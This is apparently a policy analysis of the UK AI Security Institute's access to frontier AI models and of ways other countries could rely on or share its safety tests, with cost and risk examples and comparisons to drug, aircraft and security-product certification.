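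AISI's access depends on a shorter chain for models that anyone can download, such as Kimi K3. The chain is longest for a model like Mythos 5.1, which a company gives only to selected partners because it is so capable. AISI's access is therefore least secure for the models whose dangers outsiders have the fewest other ways to learn about.

### What AISI's money could and could not buy

AISI's budget is several times CAISI's, and that money paid for the skill that made AISI's April report useful. AISI had built a difficult test before Mythos existed, had people who could run it, and could explain the result to ministers in time for them to warn businesses. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the American government's exclusion of AISI from Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI.

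The Financial Times did not name the comparable American organisations that received Mythos 5.1, but CAISI was presumably one of them. If so, CAISI could test a model that AISI could not, despite having a fraction of AISI's funding. That would have been little help to other countries, because CAISI, unlike AISI, had largely stopped publishing its assessments.

Money may still have helped indirectly. Developers want AISI to find weaknesses before criminals do, and American agencies benefit when companies fix them. An institute with nothing to offer would probably have struggled to regain access, however good its minister was at lobbying. Narayan must have found it easier to argue for a team that had published the first successful Mythos attack. The public accounts don't show how much this mattered, because they leave out what he said and whether Britain offered anything in return.

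But the money clearly wasn't enough. AISI was as well funded on September 1, when Anthropic left it out, as it had been in June, when it tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before release. Another £50 million would not have changed its staff's nationality or made Anthropic less dependent on the White House. The extra £120 million that the government announced 13 days after the Telegraph's report can help AISI test more models, and test them more thoroughly, when it gets access to them.

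Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. In November, Byrne's committee listed the lack of legal powers to access models among ten critical weaknesses in British safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law. A law would deal with a reluctant developer, because Britain could refuse to let it sell a model there until AISI had tested it, and most companies would not want to lose British customers.

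Such a law would do much less against a reluctant American government. If London ordered Anthropic to hand over a model and Washington forbade it, the company would almost certainly obey Washington, where it has its headquarters and could face far worse penalties. Anthropic could also choose not to offer the model in Britain. The EU's AI Office had been able to enforce its powers for a month when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, but ENISA, a different EU body, still did not have that model on September 10. No European authority seems to have tried to force the company to provide it, so the EU's law remains untested, but having one did not put the EU ahead of Britain.

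That leaves diplomacy, which worked in October, at least for a while. McBride's prediction was too pessimistic about the following month, although the two years he gave AISI have barely begun. Access returned after a minister lobbied for it, and it could disappear again if another official objects. A written agreement with the United States would be harder to reverse quietly. Britain could seek one when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Burnham wants to use the presidency to agree on global standards for advanced AI, and the committee has asked ministers to publish their objectives, including cooperation on access to models, within three months. Trump has said he will resist attempts to rein in the technology.

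## Could one institute test models for other countries?

Britain can share AISI's expertise without anyone's permission, but it can't promise another country a test of a particular American model. It could still help in four main ways. A foreign government can read what AISI publishes, receive results in confidence, or sign a mutual recognition agreement, under which governments accept each other's tests. Several governments can also pay for an institute together.

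Under any of these arrangements, the tester has to keep its access to models, and its agreements with developers have to let it share its findings with the relying country. Its tests have to cover that country's languages, infrastructure and threats. The country needs people who can judge the results, and the results have to arrive in time for it to act. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each arrangement meets these conditions.

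| Condition | Published reports | Confidential sharing | Mutual recognition | Joint institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester keeps access | No guarantee | No guarantee, but AISI can warn partners of gaps | No guarantee | No guarantee, but more governments can lobby |
| Results can be passed on | Only what is safe to publish | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | Yes, if contracts name every member |
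| Tests fit the country | By luck | Partners can ask | Only if the agreement requires it | Members can insist |
| Country can judge results | Needs a few experts | Needs a few experts, who see more | Easy to neglect | Through its own staff there |
| Results arrive in time | Sometimes | Most likely | Slow to negotiate, then quick | Depends on how members decide |

### Reading what AISI publishes

This is what most governments do now, and Britain's official plans don't go far beyond it. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (April 2026), Kendall called for closer work with "middle powers", countries with some influence over AI but far less than the United States or China. Sandle names France, Germany and Canada as examples. Kendall wanted Britain to become an "indispensable partner" to such countries by investing with them and by sharing AISI's research and experience of testing. She did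 not offer to test models for them. The guidance the Network published in July kept part of her promise, but it is of little use to governments that have no testers.

Others want AISI to do more. Writing for CEPA, a think tank, Marta Granados Hernández argues that governments will need an independent appraisal when the next AI scare comes, and that London is the best place to get one. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, thinks Britain is well placed to help lead work on safety guidelines, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Granados Hernández quotes Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, calling its partnership with the US government "very robust". She wrote before the dispute over access in September, and his description soon looked too optimistic. Bradley's doubt that any single evaluator could set global standards has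 proved more accurate.

Other countries benefit from some of AISI's work even if they never read its reports. According to the same article, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and all of them were fixed before release. The fixes made GPT-5 safer in Norway and Kenya as well as in Britain. Because other governments get this benefit for free, they have less reason to help pay for AISI.

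Countries can't learn everything they need from another country's tests. AISI's April report on Mythos described an attack on a fictional company, so a Canadian hospital would still have had to check its own network.

### Sharing results in confidence

AISI could tell trusted governments more than it tells the public. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts information by how much damage a leak could do and how developers would react to sharing it. Thurnherr would share testing standards, software and lessons about running an institute with the whole Network by default. She would decide case by case whether to share the results of pre-release tests once the model is out. She would not give the Network access to the model, or the test results before release, though she thinks AISI might share some of this with particular allies.

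Her caution makes sense, given the risk of leaks and AISI's need for developers' goodwill. But it means AISI is least free to share pre-release test results, which are the ones a foreign government would most like to have.

AISI could negotiate some of this in advance. Its agreements with developers could name a few governments that may receive a short warning before release and a fuller report afterwards. A developer would probably accept a fixed list of allies more readily than a request to share results in the middle of a test. The warning could list only what defenders should fix and leave out the methods testers used on the model.

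Britain's memorandum with Australia is a modest step in this direction. The two institutes plan to share insights about what AI can do, carry out joint research and exchange staff, according to IT Pro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. The shared insights do not have to include test reports. The staff exchanges may prove more useful, because an Australian who has spent a year running AISI's tests will know what to ask about its later results.

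Unlike readers of a public report, partners can also ask for tests that suit their needs. According to UK AISI, France's institute advises testers with limited resources to start by identifying the decision a test will inform, who will make it, and which results would change it. A government that tells AISI it is deciding whether to disconnect old hospital equipment should get a more useful answer than one that asks whether a model is dangerous.

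### Accepting each other's tests

*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AISI and the EU AI Office should recognise each other's results and agree on who tests which systems. Tests that need sensitive information or special access to a model would be kept separate. Tests of unreleased frontier models usually need both, so the plan would leave out much of AISI's most valuable work. The Network's founders were even more cautious. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) lists what their Seoul Statement said cooperation "may include". The list has items such as coordinating research and developing evaluations together, but not accepting each other's results.

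Companies would gain from mutual recognition. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that developers won't want to set up access differently for each institute, or wait through several tests that produce the same evidence. It also suggests that institutes could specialise, with one studying the inner workings of models and another studying their effect on biological skills. If Britain needed other countries' tests as much as they needed AISI's, it would have more reason to keep the agreement.

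AISI doesn't declare systems safe, so other governments could recognise only its findings, for example, that a model completed an attack in three of ten attempts. Each government would still have to decide whether that success rate was too high.

A link between the UK's AISI and the EU would raise the same problem as the German institute's ties to its parent agencies, because the EU's AI Office is a regulator. Developers might stop volunteering models to AISI if its findings could lead to an EU fine.

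### An institute that several governments pay for

Most proposals for shared institutions go beyond testing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists earlier ideas, such as a multinational consortium and a framework convention. In June 2026, experts and officials met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss AI safety. Some wanted middle powers to create an authority over AI companies, separate from the United States and China, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. The same week, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States.

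ECFR's *Capability club* proposes that middle powers pool money to develop their own models, not to test other people's. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) lists independent evaluation among the roles middle powers could play. The foundation offered about $10 million in grants for work on these roles, which would fund AISI for roughly six weeks.

Enough governments may be interested in sharing testers. In the autumn, 20 countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, called for measures to control frontier models. This group is the most likely to want to share Britain's testers, who are the most experienced, but Britain did not join it. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes Britain's absence and urges it to coordinate such countries.

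A joint institute could build on AISI, with members paying a share, sending staff and helping to choose the tests. The Network's three exercises show why helping to choose the tests matters. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the 2025 exercise on agents, but the records don't show it running any tests, and the lead institute's tools scored its tasks. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and no Indian institute took part.

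The records show no tests run by Canada either, so poverty doesn't fully explain this division of work. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have chosen its role, and that the reports may leave out some of what participants did. They recommend that each participant lead the work, including scoring, on at least one type of harm and get direct access to the models.

A joint institute staffed by its member countries would fit its tests better to their needs, and each member's staff could explain the results at home. But a developer or the White House could easily object to ten governments' employees handling an unreleased model. The export order of June 2026 excluded all foreign nationals, so a more international staff would not have helped. Members could offer a larger combined market, which a company would be more reluctant to lose than Britain's alone. They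 would also have to let the testers report without a vote by members, or negotiations over each report could take longer than the test.

### Relying less on early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather AISI did more work that doesn't depend on being given access to models. They want it to help build a British industry of private testing firms and to define the capabilities firms need before they test AI for critical infrastructure. The UK's national accreditation service could then certify those firms. They also propose research on verification technology and on ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. They think AISI could be an "honest broker" in such work because it belongs to neither AI superpower.

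Other countries could then hire certified British firms or train their own testers on AISI's software. A firm could test the AI system a foreign bank has installed, which AISI's tests of new models don't cover. But most governments lack early warning about models they can't get, and they would receive less of it if AISI moved staff to other work. The plan is better as a backup in case access is lost again than as a replacement for early testing.

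### What pooling saves and what it risks

This example uses invented numbers to show how much countries could save by sharing a tester, after coordination costs. Suppose n = 5 countries want the same model tested, and a thorough test costs F = £2 million. Separate tests cost nF = £10 million in total. A shared test costs F plus a coordination cost of, say, C = £1.5 million, for a total of £3.5 million. The saving is (n − 1)F − C = £6.5 million. If the countries split the cost equally, each pays £0.7 million instead of £2 million.

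Coordination gets more expensive as the group grows. If every pair of countries has to agree terms, at £150,000 a pair, a group of five needs ten agreements and C is £1.5 million. A group of 27 needs 351 agreements, and coordination then costs slightly more than pooling saves. Having each partner deal only with the lead institute is much cheaper, because a group of five then needs four agreements instead of ten. But the lead then makes most of the decisions, much as Adan and colleagues found in the joint exercises.

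Pooling also reduces the number of testers looking for flaws. Suppose each tester has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. If all five countries rely on one tester, all five miss the flaw 30% of the time. Two independent testers would both miss it 9% of the time (30% × 30%).

In practice the testers wouldn't be independent, because they all need the same developer to give them the model and the American government to allow it. Suppose this shared dependence makes every tester miss the flaw 20% of the time, and that otherwise each has a 12.5% chance of missing it through its own mistakes. Each tester still misses the flaw 30% of the time overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), but the chance that two testers both miss it is now about 21% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125²).

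| Who tests (invented numbers) | Cost per model | All miss the flaw, if independent | All miss it, if access is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One institute for five countries | £3.5 million | 30% | 30% |
| Two institutes for five countries | £5.5 million | 9% | 21% |
| Five national institutes | £10 million | 0.2% | 20% |

With shared access, three more institutes cost another £4.5 million and lower the risk by about one percentage point. The 20% is an assumption, but the pattern holds for any sizeable shared cause. After the second tester, it is better to spend money on a different way to get access to the models, such as a legal right to test them, than on another institute that needs permission from the same people.

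Shared methods have a similar effect, and Thurnherr warns of a "monoculture" if institutes avoid all duplication. Two institutes should therefore test some of the same things, even if a finance ministry considers the overlap wasteful.

### Medicines, aircraft and security products

Governments already rely on each other's tests in other fields, such as medicine. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance describes reliance as giving significant weight to another regulator's assessment while remaining responsible for one's own decision. Since January 2024, Britain's medicines regulator has offered a faster route for drugs already approved by certain foreign regulators, including those of the United States, the EU and Japan. It aims to decide within 60 days in simple cases and 110 in others, and it can still refuse approval.

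Drug regulators can rely on each other's work largely because a company can't sell a medicine without approval, so it has a strong reason to give each regulator its data. Drug trials also follow international standards, and the relying regulator has scientists who can assess the data. Even so, trust took a long time to build. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to accept each other's inspections of medicine factories, but the American regulator did not finish recognising the inspectors of every EU country until 2019. AI institutes are three years old, and they have no legal power to approve models before sale and no settled standards for testing them.

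Aircraft certification shows how relying on another country's tests can go wrong. The authority in the manufacturer's country certifies a design, and others usually approve it after a lighter check. The American Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, and foreign authorities followed. Crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019 killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software acting on a faulty sensor reading repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, so countries that relied on the FAA were also relying on Boeing. An international review later found that the FAA had not been adequately aware of how the software worked.

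Foreign regulators could still act on their own. China and the EU grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did. European and Canadian authorities then carried out their own reviews, and the European regulator let the aircraft fly again about ten weeks after the FAA did. Regulators continued to recognize FAA certification but checked it more closely. The Bloomberg column in Mint cites the FAA as a model for giving AISI more authority, but the 737 MAX raises the question of how much any tester depends on the company it tests. AISI has the advantage of running its own tests, but the developer still decides which version of the model AISI gets.

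The Common Criteria arrangement for security products, such as firewalls and smart cards, comes closest to having one institute test for many countries. It dates from 1998 and has about 30 members, some of which issue certificates while others only accept them. The maker pays a licensed laboratory to test its product, and a national body checks the laboratory's work. Members can accept each other's certificates because they use the same detailed criteria and inspect each other's certification bodies.

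In 2014 the countries in the arrangement limited automatic recognition mostly to fairly basic tests, partly to make results easier to reproduce. The arrangement also excludes national security uses. Each certificate covers only one version of a product in one configuration, and testing can take so many months that the maker may have changed the product before it ends. An AI developer can replace a model in weeks, so certificates from a similar system for AI would be out of date almost as soon as they were issued. Such a system could still work for routine automated tests, which institutes can run quickly and repeat.

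### Relying on AISI or building a national team

The best argument for relying on AISI is that most countries would otherwise get a worse test or none. A new institute needs years to build difficult tests and find people who can run them, and even then developers may not give it early access. A country that relies on AISI can use its few specialists to protect its own hospitals and power stations instead of repeating British work.

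AISI works for British ministers, so if a British bank and a Norwegian one both need an urgent answer, the British bank will probably get it first. A country that has stopped training its own testers can't quickly start again if AISI loses access to models or sets different priorities. Adan and colleagues argue that getting access through others, without control over what to test and publish, can entrench dependence. This is a good objection to relying on AISI for everything but a weaker one to using its results, because a country that ignored them would depend just as much on American decisions and know less about the models.

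The case for a national team is strongest in an emergency. A minister who has to decide tonight whether to disconnect a hospital network needs advisers who answer to her and know that network well enough to tell her whether a foreign report applies to it. Such a team can also draw on outside researchers. Australia used researchers from five outside organisations for the Network's exercise on languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

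But having a national team doesn't give a country access to the model. Few people can do this work, so a country that tried to copy AISI would also have to compete for staff with AISI and the EU AI Office, and could weaken the institutes whose results it uses. A smaller team would avoid most of this competition. Eight people at the top of AISI's normal pay range would cost about £1.5 million a year with pension contributions, a fortieth of AISI's budget. Although such a team could not have tested Mythos in April, it could have explained to its country's banks what AISI's report meant for them.
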